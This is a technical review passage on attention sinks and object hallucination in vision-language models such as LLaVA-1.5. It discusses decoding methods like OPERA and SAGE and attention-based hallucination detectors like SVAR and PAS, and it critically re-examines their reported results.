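The main difficulty is detecting the stripe early enough. A high weight in the first row under a full stop is not yet a stripe, because a token may attend strongly to its neighbour for many reasons. The software needs several more tokens to detect that they all attend to the same place, and by then the hallucination may already be in the text. In the skateboard caption, just five tokens separate the full stop from "cars".

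The penalty is also less effective once every beam contains a stripe. Candidates that continue the same beam share all the rows except the last. Suppose the first four rows of a column give a product of 16, and the scaled weight in the fifth is 2 for one candidate and 1.9 for another. Their penalties are 32 and 30.4. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so their relative probability changes only as much as if the first candidate alone had a penalty of 1.6. This can change the next word, but it can't remove a false object several words back. Removing that object requires a competing beam without the stripe, which sometimes doesn't exist.

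OPERA therefore also has a rollback, which Huang and colleagues call retrospection-allocation. At each step, OPERA records which column has the largest product. If the same column is recorded at least 15 times in the recent window, OPERA returns to the token at the top of that column, deletes what follows, and chooses a different next token. If the column under the full stop triggered a rollback in the skateboard example, the next sentence could no longer start with "Additionally".

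Counting how often a token has the largest product avoids needing a threshold for the product itself, whose typical size varies from model to model. Two rules prevent endless loops. A rollback can't go further back than the previous one did, and after five returns to the same token, the software steps back one more token.

OPERA's penalty doesn't measure image attention, so it can favour one caption over another without changing how much either depends on the image. However, the released code requires the positions of the image tokens and, according to *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also rewards high image attention during the first ten generated tokens. Some of OPERA's measured benefit may therefore come from this reward rather than from avoiding columnar patterns.

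### How well OPERA works

Huang and colleagues tested OPERA on 500 COCO images with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." and a 512-token limit. They also tested the penalty and the rollback separately. The table gives CHAIR_S in percent.

| Decoding method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.8 | 45.0 | 31.8 | 55.8 |
| Beam search | 55.6 | 48.8 | 30.6 | 50.4 |
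| Beam search with rollback only | 50.0 | 46.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |
| Beam search with penalty only | 48.2 | 45.2 | 27.4 | 41.8 |
| OPERA (both) | 46.4 | 44.6 | 26.2 | 36.2 |

OPERA did better than beam search on all four models, by between 4.2 and 14.2 percentage points. The penalty and the rollback each helped on their own, and the penalty usually helped more. Adding the rollback to the penalty lowered CHAIR_S by another 5.6 points for Shikra but by only 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5.

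For LLaVA-1.5, OPERA's apparent benefit depends heavily on the baseline. Beam search produced more captions with hallucinations than greedy decoding, and OPERA roughly cancelled out the difference, with hallucinations in 44.6% of captions against 45.0% for greedy decoding. OPERA did have an advantage in CHAIR_I, with 12.8% against 14.7% for greedy decoding and 13.9% for beam search.

The results for LLaVA-1.5 also depend on the settings. Its CHAIR_S was 41.2% with two candidates per beam instead of five, and 49.0% with eight, which is slightly worse than beam search. The improvement at the default settings was 21 captions out of 500, and changing one setting could nearly double it or eliminate it. The evidence from InstructBLIP and Shikra is stronger because their scores stayed below those of beam search at every setting tested.

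Changing the penalty weight α from 0.1 to 10 had no consistent effect on the amount of hallucination in any of the models. This is not very surprising, because the products grow so quickly that a strong stripe gets a large penalty even at a low α, and a weak one gets almost none even at a high α.

If each summary token adds to the risk, OPERA should help more in long captions. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with a limit of 64 tokens, which allows a comparison:

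| Model | Fall in CHAIR_S, 64 tokens | Fall in CHAIR_S, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 4.8 points | 9.2 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6 points | 4.2 points |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1.0 point | 4.4 points |
| Shikra | 6.0 points | 14.2 points |

Three of the models fit the prediction. For LLaVA-1.5, the whole benefit was already present at 64 tokens, only a few sentences into the caption.

Some of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. The share of MiniGPT-4's captions that contained a hallucination (CHAIR_S) fell from 30.6% to 26.2%, but the share of object mentions that were false (CHAIR_I) stayed at 9.5%, as one would expect if the captions mentioned fewer objects. Huang and colleagues observed that OPERA made the text slightly shorter, and they suggest that the missing text consisted of hallucinations.

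The breakfast bowl example shows how this can happen. With beam search, LLaVA-1.5 mentions the bowl and spoon, then a bottle, a cup and a book. With OPERA, it uses the rest of the caption to describe where the bananas are and how the dish looks. Keeping to objects it has already named is a safe way to avoid hallucination, but it would also leave out any real objects elsewhere in the image. The CHAIR tests did not include recall, so they can't show how often that happened.

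Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the captions with detailed human descriptions of image regions. The share of hallucinated sentences was lower with OPERA, by up to about 30% relative to greedy decoding. GPT-4's ratings for grammar and fluency were about as high as with beam search, so the penalty did not noticeably damage the writing. OPERA has done less well in later comparisons, including the one that Jung and colleagues ran for SPARC, where its results were weak.

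OPERA made little difference on POPE's yes/no questions for most models. F1 rose from 84.9 to 85.4 for LLaVA-1.5, from 84.4 to 84.8 for InstructBLIP and from 82.5 to 82.7 for Shikra. MiniGPT-4 gained more, rising from 70.3 to 73.3. Huang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the short answers, because a stripe hardly has time to form in fewer than ten tokens. *Verb Mirage* also found that OPERA had only marginal or inconsistent effects on short questions about actions, such as whether someone in the image is washing a cup.

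One would expect this pattern from a method that works on accumulated text. It also shows that accumulated text can't be the only source of hallucination, because models make mistakes on one-word answers too. Huang and colleagues name two kinds of failure that OPERA can't repair. Sometimes the language prior is so strong that none of the candidates is a good alternative. In other cases the model misperceives the image, for instance because two objects have similar shapes or colours or the resolution is low.

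### Punctuation as a checkpoint

In a more recent method, *SAGE*, Shukla and Kira (2026) check the text against the image at the same tokens (punctuation marks and conjunctions) rather than trying to avoid them. They report that 88.4% of hallucinations occur within five decoding steps after such a token.

This figure has the same weakness as the earlier one. In the breakfast caption, about 58% of the words after the first comma are within five words of a punctuation mark or a conjunction on SAGE's list. The reported 88.4% is well above that, but the 58% covers words of all kinds. Shukla and Kira do not report the rate for real objects, which could also be above 58% because objects tend to come early in a clause.

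SAGE also identifies its sinks from a fixed list of words and symbols, without measuring how much attention each one receives. The list includes commas, full stops, colons and dashes, along with "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet". Whenever the model writes one of them, the software does the following:

1. A part-of-speech tagger picks out the nouns and adjectives written since the last checkpoint.
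2. The software maps the checkpoint token's attention over the image. It uses the middle layers and the head with the most image attention.
3. It makes a second map with Grad-CAM, a technique that uses gradients to estimate which parts of the image most influenced the model's score for a word. The maps for all the selected words are merged into one.
4. It divides the area that the two maps share by the total area that they cover.
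5. If the result is above 0.5, it sharpens the model's attention on the regions already in focus. Otherwise it spreads the attention more widely over the image.

SAGE changes the attention itself, whereas OPERA only chooses between texts. SAGE is also faster than a search over 25 candidates, adding an average of 10.8% to decoding time, most of it for Grad-CAM.

Shukla and Kira report large improvements. On COCO images, they compared SAGE with OPERA and five other methods, and also removed parts of SAGE to see what each contributed. All scores are CHAIR_S percentages, averaged over runs with limits of 256 and 512 tokens.

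| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA | 46.7 | 45.2 | 26.0 | 37.2 | 23.7 |
| SAGE, checking every 10 tokens | 38.2 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 41.3 | 34.6 |
| SAGE without Grad-CAM | 54.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 38.3 |
| SAGE | 25.7 | 21.3 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 21.1 |

SAGE does not seem to achieve this by leaving objects out. On AMBER, a benchmark that also measures the share of objects in an image that the caption mentions, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 57.2% with SAGE and 45.3% with OPERA. OPERA's figure was the lowest of the seven methods for that model, which fits the suspicion that OPERA makes captions less complete.

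The size of the improvement is uncertain, though. In a separate test of SAGE's settings, the same configuration gave LLaVA-1.5 a CHAIR_S of 29.7% with a limit of 512 tokens. For the scores at 256 and 512 tokens to average 21.3%, the score at 256 would have to be 12.9%. But LLaVA-1.5 normally stops long before 256 tokens, so the two limits should give almost the same captions. A different sample of images might explain part of the gap. Even 29.7% would be a clear improvement on OPERA.

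The comparison with checks every ten tokens is the most informative about sinks. In the breakfast caption, tokens on SAGE's list appear about once every eight tokens, so the two versions would intervene at similar rates. Checking at punctuation and conjunctions worked much better than checking every ten tokens for all five models, which suggests that the location of the check matters.

The location of the check may matter for reasons other than the attention that gathers there. A comma or full stop usually marks the end of a phrase, so the software has a complete group of nouns and adjectives to compare with the image. A check at a fixed interval may come mid-phrase, before the noun has appeared. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing punctuation marks that draw heavy attention with others that do not.

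The attention at these tokens was useful only when combined with Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of the image affected the prediction. When SAGE used only the attention map from the checkpoint, it did worse than OPERA on every model. Like OPERA, SAGE helps little with answers of a few words, which may contain no punctuation until they end.

### Putting information into a sink

Another way to study sinks is to change what they contain, as *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) did with the first token of the sequence. Xiao and colleagues had identified this token as the main sink in text models. The causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its vector is nearly the same for every input, however much attention later tokens give it. A full stop in the middle of a caption, by contrast, can gather information from the image and all the earlier text.

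The method removes this restriction for the first token in a single layer while the model processes the prompt. The token can then attend to the whole image and question, and everything else works as usual. Using only the first token's vector, Zhu and colleagues could then identify the correct input out of 500 in up to 68% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 97% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.2% by chance.

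Filling the first-token sink with information also reduced the attention it received in every model examined, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL. In the vision-language versions of Gemma 3, most of the freed attention went to the image, but in Qwen3-VL almost all of it went to the question and instructions. Weakening a text sink therefore doesn't necessarily return attention to the image, although the explanation behind OPERA might suggest that it would.

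Extra image attention also did not reliably reduce errors about objects. Compared with the same step-by-step prompt without the intervention, accuracy on POPE rose by 0.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and fell by 0.4 for the 12-billion-parameter one. It rose by 1.2 points for Qwen3-VL, even though attention to the image had barely increased in that model. The gains were more consistent on MMStar and M3CoT, two tests of image understanding and multi-step reasoning. Zhu and colleagues did not test long captions, where the effect on hallucination could differ.

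## Does a high attention weight on an image patch mean the model uses it?

Not necessarily. Because a head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight before adding them up, a token with a large weight and a very short value vector adds little. Suppose that two of the tokens a head attends to while the model writes "bench" are these image tokens:

| Image token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
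|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Bench | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

The wall has six times the bench's attention weight but contributes less than a third as much to the output. On an attention map, the head would seem to focus mainly on the wall.

Value-weighted attention corrects for this by measuring what each token adds to the head's output:

contribution of token j = ‖α_j v_j W_O‖

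Here α_j is the attention weight, v_j is the value vector, W_O is the matrix that converts the head's result to the size of the model's internal vectors, and the double bars stand for length. This measure identifies tokens that can't have made much difference, but it doesn't show whether the information a token added helped the model predict the right word.

### Visual sinks

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined attention maps from LLaVA-1.5. Some of the most attended patches showed the object that the model was naming, but many had nothing to do with it. These unrelated patches stayed in the same places whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Kang and colleagues call them visual sinks, by analogy with the attention sinks in text.

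Visual sinks have unusual internal vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, each position has a vector of 4,096 numbers, and visual sinks have extremely large values in dimensions 1415 and 2533. The beginning-of-sequence token, the main text sink, has large values in the same two dimensions. To identify sinks, Kang and colleagues calculate

φ(x) = max(|x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃|) / RMS(x)

where RMS(x) is the root mean square of all the numbers in the vector. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20, which means that a single dimension out of 4,096 accounts for almost a tenth of the vector's squared length. The large values appear in the second layer and persist to the last. Other models have different sink dimensions, which they inherit from their language models.

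Kang and colleagues then stopped the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks. This had little effect on performance, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it considerably. The sinks also made much smaller value-weighted contributions than other image tokens, despite their large attention weights.

### Redistributing the attention

If visual sinks contribute so little, perhaps the model could put their attention to better use. Kang and colleagues developed a method, here called attention redistribution, that changes the weights during generation without retraining the model:

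1. It leaves the last layer alone. In the other layers, it considers only heads with an image attention of at least 0.2.
2. For each of these heads, it calculates the share of image attention that falls on non-sink tokens. In the hallucination tests, it selects heads in which this share is at least 0.5.
3. In the selected heads, it takes 60% of the weight from every sink, including sinks in the text.
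4. It divides this weight among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to the weights they already have.

For example, a head might put 0.40 of its attention on the beginning-of-sequence token, 0.10 on visual sinks, 0.30 on other image tokens and 0.20 on other text. The non-sink share of its image attention is 0.30/0.40, or 75%, so the method selects it. Taking 60% of the weight from the beginning-of-sequence token and the visual sinks frees 0.30, which raises the weight on the other image tokens to 0.60. Total image attention rises from 0.40 to 0.64. Most of the freed weight comes from the beginning-of-sequence token, so an improvement wouldn't show that the visual sinks were harmful.

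The improvements on hallucination tests were small. CHAIR_S fell from 45.0% to 43.2% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 31.8% for InternVL2 and from 30.5% to 30.1% for Qwen2-VL. On POPE, F1 rose by less than one point in all six models tested. Gains were larger on some other tests, such as MMVP, which uses pairs of images that CLIP can barely tell apart. InternVL2's score on MMVP rose from 51.3% to 56.7%.

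The choice of heads was essential. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head, LLaVA-1.5 could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. So sink attention has some use. Sinks have short value vectors, so attending to them may let a head contribute almost nothing when it has no useful information to add. Moving that attention to informative tokens forces the head to contribute anyway.

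### Where the weight goes when a sink is removed

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found in *VisiPruner* that visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5 have much shorter value vectors than other image tokens. In one example, the visual sinks held a total attention weight of 0.0534. When the researchers removed them before the first layer, almost 95% of that weight moved to sinks in the system prompt, a fixed text that comes before the image, where the weight rose by 0.0505.

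The softmax could produce this result without any change in the attention scores. When a token is removed, its weight is spread over the remaining tokens in proportion to their existing weights, so most of it goes to the system prompt if the attention sinks there already have most of the weight. Image attention then falls by about 0.05, although the model has lost almost no visual information.

Fan, Zhao and colleagues also tested how the importance of highly attended image tokens varies by layer. They changed how the text could attend to the image in LLaVA-1.5 and measured the model's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

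| Change | Layers 1–2 | Layers 9–15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Block the 10% of image tokens with the most attention | 62.0 | 54.1 |
| Block all image tokens | 57.4 | 51.7 |
| Move all image attention to one image token | 62.0 | 49.4 |

In the first two layers, the model needed only one image token to attend to. In layers 9 to 15, the most attended tokens mattered a great deal, while blocking the 10% with the least attention lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. A high weight in the middle layers is therefore much better evidence that the model uses a patch than a high weight in the first layers.

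GQA answers are a word or a short phrase, so they are weak evidence about image attention during a long response. MM-Vet's 218 questions need longer answers. LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score rose from 31.2 to 33.8 when the generated tokens could not attend to the image in layers 1 to 8. It fell from 31.2 to 28.3 when they could not attend to the image in layers 9 to 15, which suggests that the same difference between layers holds for longer text.

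Even in the middle layers, attention weights are an imperfect guide to which image tokens the model uses. *VisiPruner* measures a token's influence by blocking it and calculating how much the attention output changes, so the measure takes the token's value vector into account. With only about ten image tokens kept, the model scored 31.9 on MM-Vet when they were chosen by influence and 25.4 when they were the ones receiving the most attention from the last text token.

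### Do visual sinks contain information about the image?

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, argue that there are two kinds of visual sink. One arises in the language model and has large values in the dimensions that Kang and colleagues identified. The other comes from the image encoder, which gives three to five tokens per image exceptionally long vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, these tokens have large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263 instead. On average, each encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention and each language-model sink received 1.27%, compared with 0.15% for each of the other image tokens.

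Luo and colleagues found that the encoder sinks carry information about the image as a whole. They converted these tokens into words for 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, and words for the main subject dominated far more than they did for other tokens. Models that received only the encoder sinks did well on questions about the overall content of simple images. Removing these sinks improved performance on questions about local details.

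Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. The average encoder-sink vector was almost the same in each of 1,000 images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Removing both kinds of sink from LLaVA-1.5 changed its average benchmark score only from 52.7 to 52.8, and its score on hallucination tests from 61.1 to 61.3.

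Neither result rules out that the encoder sinks contain some image information. If a few very large values are the same in every image, they can keep the cosine similarity near 1 even when the smaller values differ. And a model can do without a summary of the scene if the other 570 or so tokens contain the same information. The two papers also disagree about attention. Luo and colleagues found that encoder sinks receive about seven times as much attention as other tokens, whereas Fan, Tong and colleagues report that the language model gives them little attention. The papers set different minimum vector lengths for encoder sinks, 100 and 75, so they may be describing slightly different sets of tokens.

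### Blind tokens and inert tokens

An earlier version of the idea, in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), used attention alone. The paper defined blind tokens as image tokens whose attention is more than one standard deviation above the average for the image. Zeroing these tokens barely changed the model's answers to yes/no questions, while zeroing all the other image tokens often left "yes" and "no" about equally likely.

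This comparison is weak evidence that blind tokens are uninformative, because the other tokens make up most of the image. Blocking an equal number of random tokens, as Kang and colleagues did, is a fairer test. The definition also doesn't distinguish a sink from a patch that attracts attention because it shows the right object.

Woo and colleagues' decoding method, AvisC, runs the model a second time with only the blind tokens. It then calculates (1 + α)ℓ − αℓ*, where ℓ and ℓ* are the logits from the full image and from the blind tokens, and α is 2.5 or 3, depending on the model. This favours words that depend on the rest of the image. On POPE questions about randomly chosen absent objects in COCO images, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% in one model and from 84.5% to 87.9% in another. AvisC remains a standard comparison, for example in *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of similar decoding methods.

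*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies uninformative tokens by their contents instead. It applies the logit lens to every image token in every layer. A patch showing a phone eventually decodes to "phone", but some highly attended background tokens decode to the same unrelated word, such as "kwiet", layer after layer. The paper calls these inert tokens.

To find inert image tokens automatically, the method first identifies words that dominate the readings of many image tokens and occur at tokens with high attention. It then classifies an image token as inert if these words make up a large enough share of its readings across the layers. In LLaVA-1.5, only about 1% of image tokens are inert, but about 75% of these are among the 5% with the most attention. This is partly because the method uses attention to choose the words.

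Like visual sinks, inert tokens lie mostly in the background, and blocking them hardly affects POPE scores. But the two groups overlap only partly, and Kang and colleagues' activation test misses about 43% of inert tokens. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote "phone" in one caption, two of the five background tokens that persistently attracted attention had no unusually large values in dimensions 1415 and 2533. These two could be encoder sinks, which have their large values elsewhere. About 70% of blind tokens lie in the background, almost the same share as for random tokens, compared with 79% each for inert tokens and visual sinks.

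Chen and colleagues also found that, in the 300 heads with the most image attention, a larger share of that attention fell on inert tokens when the model named a hallucinated object than when it named a real one. They interpret this as inert tokens hijacking the model's attention. But the share can also rise when attention to the inert tokens stays the same. For example, if the inert tokens keep a weight of 0.05 while the weight on the rest of the image falls from 0.15 to 0.10, their share rises from 25% to 33%.

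An intervention also counts against the idea that inert tokens cause hallucination by taking attention away from the image. Chen and colleagues reduced attention to the inert tokens while using their own method to strengthen image attention. CHAIR_S did not improve. It was 18.2% without the reduction and between 19.0% and 20.2% with it, depending on the size of the reduction.

### An older dispute about attention

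Researchers have argued about whether attention explains predictions in text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights can be one of several possible explanations, and that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately from the model that produced them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use different weights, the alternatives were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. The original weights were also more useful to a simpler model that classified film reviews, with an F1 of 0.91 against 0.70 for the alternatives. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the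 dispute mostly concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The dispute is a reason to test what attention weights mean in a vision-language model, but it can't settle the question for a network with 1,024 heads.

### What total image attention measures

Total image attention is the sum of the weight on informative patches and the weight on sinks. For example, two object tokens can both have an image attention of 0.20 when one has 0.04 on sinks and 0.16 on the rest of the image, and the other has 0.12 on sinks and 0.08 on the rest.

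Based on Luo and colleagues' averages, a sink receives roughly eight times as much attention as another image token. If ten of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens were sinks, they would receive about 12% of the image attention. Yang and colleagues measured only 11% less image attention for hallucinated objects than for real ones (17.8% against 20.0%), so a change in sink attention could hide or produce much of that difference.

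Constant sink attention would not affect a detector, because it would add the same amount to every object token's score. Sink attention becomes a problem when it varies with the word, the position in the caption or the head. Researchers can leave out the sinks when adding up the weights, but the result depends on which tokens they classify as sinks. They can also use value-weighted contributions, which require no such classification, or focus on the middle layers, where attention weights are a better guide to what the model uses.

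## How well does the amount of image attention detect hallucinated objects?

Image attention in the middle layers is a useful but weak signal of hallucination. In the best-known test, by Jiang and colleagues, a random real object had more image attention than a random hallucinated one about 74% of the time. A small network trained on the separate values from each attention head reached about 90%, although some of what it learned probably has little to do with the image.

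Jiang and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 to describe 2,000 COCO images in detail, using greedy decoding. They compared the captions with the COCO annotations and identified 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object tokens. For these tokens, they examined the image attention of every head in every layer.

### Two stages in the middle layers

Image attention for real objects was consistently high in layers 5 to 26 (numbered from 0 to 31). Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to divide this range into two stages, layers 5 to 18 and layers 19 to 26. When they applied the lens to the output of the attention heads in each layer, that output favoured the correct object word weakly in the first stage and more strongly in the second. When they applied it to the image tokens, the resulting words had little to do with the patches in the first stage but matched what the patches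 showed in the second.

Jiang and colleagues call layers 5 to 18 visual information enrichment. In their account, the position that will predict the object word is collecting visual information that the output layer can't yet decode into words. They call layers 19 to 26 semantic refinement, because the image tokens can now be decoded into meaningful words and attending to them moves the prediction towards the object's name. In the last five layers, image attention is low and the lens tends to decode image tokens as punctuation marks or conjunctions. They suggest these layers mainly handle grammar.

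The blocking experiments in *VisiPruner* also point to the middle layers. The boundary at layer 18 is less certain, because it may mark where the logit lens can first decode the image tokens rather than where the model starts to interpret the image. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of boundaries is somewhat subjective.

### The SVAR score

Real and hallucinated objects differed visibly in the first of these stages. In one caption, many heads in layers 5 to 18 attended strongly to the image when LLaVA-1.5 wrote "bus" and "car", which were in the image. Fewer did so for "people" and "fire hydrant", which were not. To turn this into a score, Jiang and colleagues average image attention over the heads in each layer and add up the layers:

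SVAR₅₋₁₈ = (1/H) × Σ (ℓ = 5 to 18) Σ (h = 1 to H) VAR(ℓ, h)

VAR(ℓ, h) is the image attention of head h in layer ℓ, and H is the number of heads per layer (32 in this model). With 14 layers, the score can range from 0 to 14. The table shows the calculation for a toy model with two layers of two heads each.

| Object token | Layer 1, head 1 | Layer 1, head 2 | Layer 2, head 1 | Layer 2, head 2 | SVAR |
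|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bus" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| "people" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 |
| "car" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.40 would flag only "people". "Bus" and "car" have the same score even though different heads attended to the image for each word, because the score is an average over heads.

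In LLaVA-1.5, SVAR averaged 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, which means the image received about 12% and 9% of the attention per layer. A t-test gave a p-value of about 10⁻²¹³, but with more than 6,000 tokens, even a modest difference produces a tiny p-value. The test results imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 within each group, slightly more than the 0.45 difference between the averages, so the groups overlap considerably. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real objects would catch only about 35% of hallucinated ones.

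The AUROC of 74% reflects this overlap. The paper also reports an average precision of 88%. Average precision is the share of selected cases that are positive, averaged over progressively looser thresholds. Even a random ranking would score about 70%, because real objects are the positive class and make up 70% of the cases. If hallucinated objects were the positive class instead, the AUROC would stay the same, but the average precision would be about 30% for a random ranking and, if the bell-curve assumption holds, roughly 55% for SVAR.

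SVAR's AUROC was still almost nine percentage points higher than that of internal confidence, an earlier measure that applies the logit lens to every image token in every layer and takes the highest probability for the object word.

Two other groups have repeated the test on COCO images, one with 1,000 images (*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, 2026) and the other with 5,000 (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, *PAS*, 2025). All values in the table are AUROC in percent.

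| Model | Jiang and colleagues | *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 74 | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 75 | 74.7 | – |
| MiniGPT-4 | 74 | – | 88.0 |
| Shikra | 68 | – | 71.9 |

The result for LLaVA-1.5 clearly replicates, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 14-point gap between the groups' results for MiniGPT-4 is too large to come from the choice of images alone. The groups may have labelled or counted objects differently, for example when a caption mentions the same object twice.

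### Training a network on separate heads

Averaging discards information, so Jiang and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to classify object tokens from the image attention of each head. For layers 5 to 18, the network's input is 448 numbers. They trained separate networks for other layers. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

| Layers | Inputs | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) |
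|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 160 | 89.6 | 82.6 | 66.2 |
| 5–18 | 448 | 90.2 | 84.5 | 72.3 |
| 19–26 | 256 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 68.9 |
| 27–31 | 160 | 84.3 | 77.7 | 63.6 |
| All | 1,024 | 90.3 | 84.5 | 71.3 |

Recall in this table must refer to hallucinated objects. If the network for layers 5 to 18 had recognised only 72% of the real objects, its accuracy would have been at most about 80%, which is lower than the table reports. The figures therefore imply that it detected 72% of the hallucinated objects and wrongly flagged about 10% of the real ones. At the same false-alarm rate, SVAR would detect about half as many hallucinated objects.

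Jiang and colleagues take the result for layers 5 to 18 as support for their account of visual information enrichment. But layers 0 to 4 did almost as well, with about a third as many inputs. The test set had only about 1,250 tokens, so the 0.6-point difference is too small to show that one range is better.

The result for layers 0 to 4 is also hard to explain if the network mainly detects whether the model has found the object in the image. The model has barely begun to process the image tokens in these layers, and in the *VisiPruner* experiments it needed only one image token in the first two layers. The network has probably learned some other difference between the two groups.

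Position in the caption may be one reason image attention helps detect hallucinated objects, because these objects tend to come later. Image attention falls as the model generates more text, so a network given hundreds of attention values could estimate quite well how much text the model has already written.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues provide evidence for this explanation, although they interpret it differently. They measured how well the attention in layer 0 of LLaVA-1.5 detected hallucinations when they added it up over different parts of the input:

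| Attention to | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Generated text | 84.2 |
| Image | 84.1 |
| Instruction | 83.9 |
| Beginning-of-sequence token | 83.1 |

The beginning-of-sequence token comes before the image, so its vector can't contain information about the objects in the image. Yet attention to this token was nearly as good a signal as attention to the image. The simplest explanation is dilution, which would mean that all four sums partly measure the length of the text.

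Hoang-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that the model sometimes switches to a less reliable mode in which it depends on its own earlier text. Their detection score, PAS, is based on attention to that text. They also measured dependence on the image without using attention, by calculating how much the object word's logit fell when they replaced the image with others from the dataset. This gave an AUROC of 76.6% for LLaVA-1.5, 88.1% for MiniGPT-4 and 79.0% for Shikra. These results link hallucination to weak dependence on the image, but they don't show that PAS measures that dependence.

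Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) tested the role of position directly in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*. For LLaVA-1.5, an object's position in the caption alone separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 81%, better than SVAR in the original study. When Hsu and colleagues compared objects with the same distribution of positions, SVAR fell to 51%, almost exactly chance, and PAS fell to between 51% and 53% in all five models they tested. Zohrabi and colleagues also attribute much of the average difference in image attention to position and repetition.

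Position may not explain everything a trained network learns. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states, the internal vectors at each position, still reached 76% to 89% after the same correction. But the extra information need not come from the image. Hsu and colleagues also trained a classifier on a version of each model that was given the caption but not the image. It reached 81% for LLaVA-1.5, no better than position alone, and 82% to 88% for four newer models, compared with 67% to 72% for position. The wording of a caption can therefore indicate that an object is likely to be hallucinated, and a network trained on attention could pick up the same clues.

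### Measurements with other methods and models

Two other groups found the same difference between real and hallucinated objects. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, object to using raw attention weights from single layers, because each layer mixes information between tokens. They used relevancy maps, which trace the influence of each input token through the whole network. For each object word, they calculated

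relative image relevancy = total relevancy of the image tokens / total relevancy of all tokens

They applied this to InstructBLIP's descriptions of images from AMBER, which lists the objects that are present and those that models are likely to hallucinate. Relative image relevancy was markedly lower for hallucinated objects, which makes it less likely that the difference is peculiar to raw attention weights. But hallucinated objects also came later, and relevancy fell as the text grew, so position could again explain some or all of the difference. Fazli and colleagues also found that InstructBLIP usually assigned hallucinated words a lower probability, a signal that doesn't require attention weights.

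In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 500 COCO images to compare image attention for real and hallucinated objects in MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. Average image attention was higher for real objects in every layer of both models, including layers outside those that Jiang and colleagues associate with collecting visual information. This pattern would be expected if position affected attention in all layers.

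They also measured the entropy of image attention, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly over the image and low when it concentrates on a few patches. If hallucination resulted from unfocused attention, hallucinated objects should have higher entropy. This was true in MiniGPT-4, but in some layers of Shikra average entropy was higher for real objects. The differences were also tiny, and for individual heads they appeared only after the fifth decimal place.

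These differences may be so small because of how they were calculated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report applying a softmax to the attention weights before computing the entropy averages, although the weights had already been through one. A second softmax makes small numbers almost equal. For example, a patch with a weight of 0.10 has ten times as much attention as one with a weight of 0.01, but only about 1.09 times as much after another softmax. The results are therefore weak evidence that the spread of attention doesn't matter.

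A different version of the measure separated hallucinated from real objects more clearly. It takes each image token's highest attention weight across the heads in a layer and calculates the entropy of these maximum weights. In MiniGPT-4, this entropy was significantly higher for hallucinated objects. But it had a correlation of −0.85 with the sum of the same weights, so it adds little information beyond the amount of attention.

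### Practical limits

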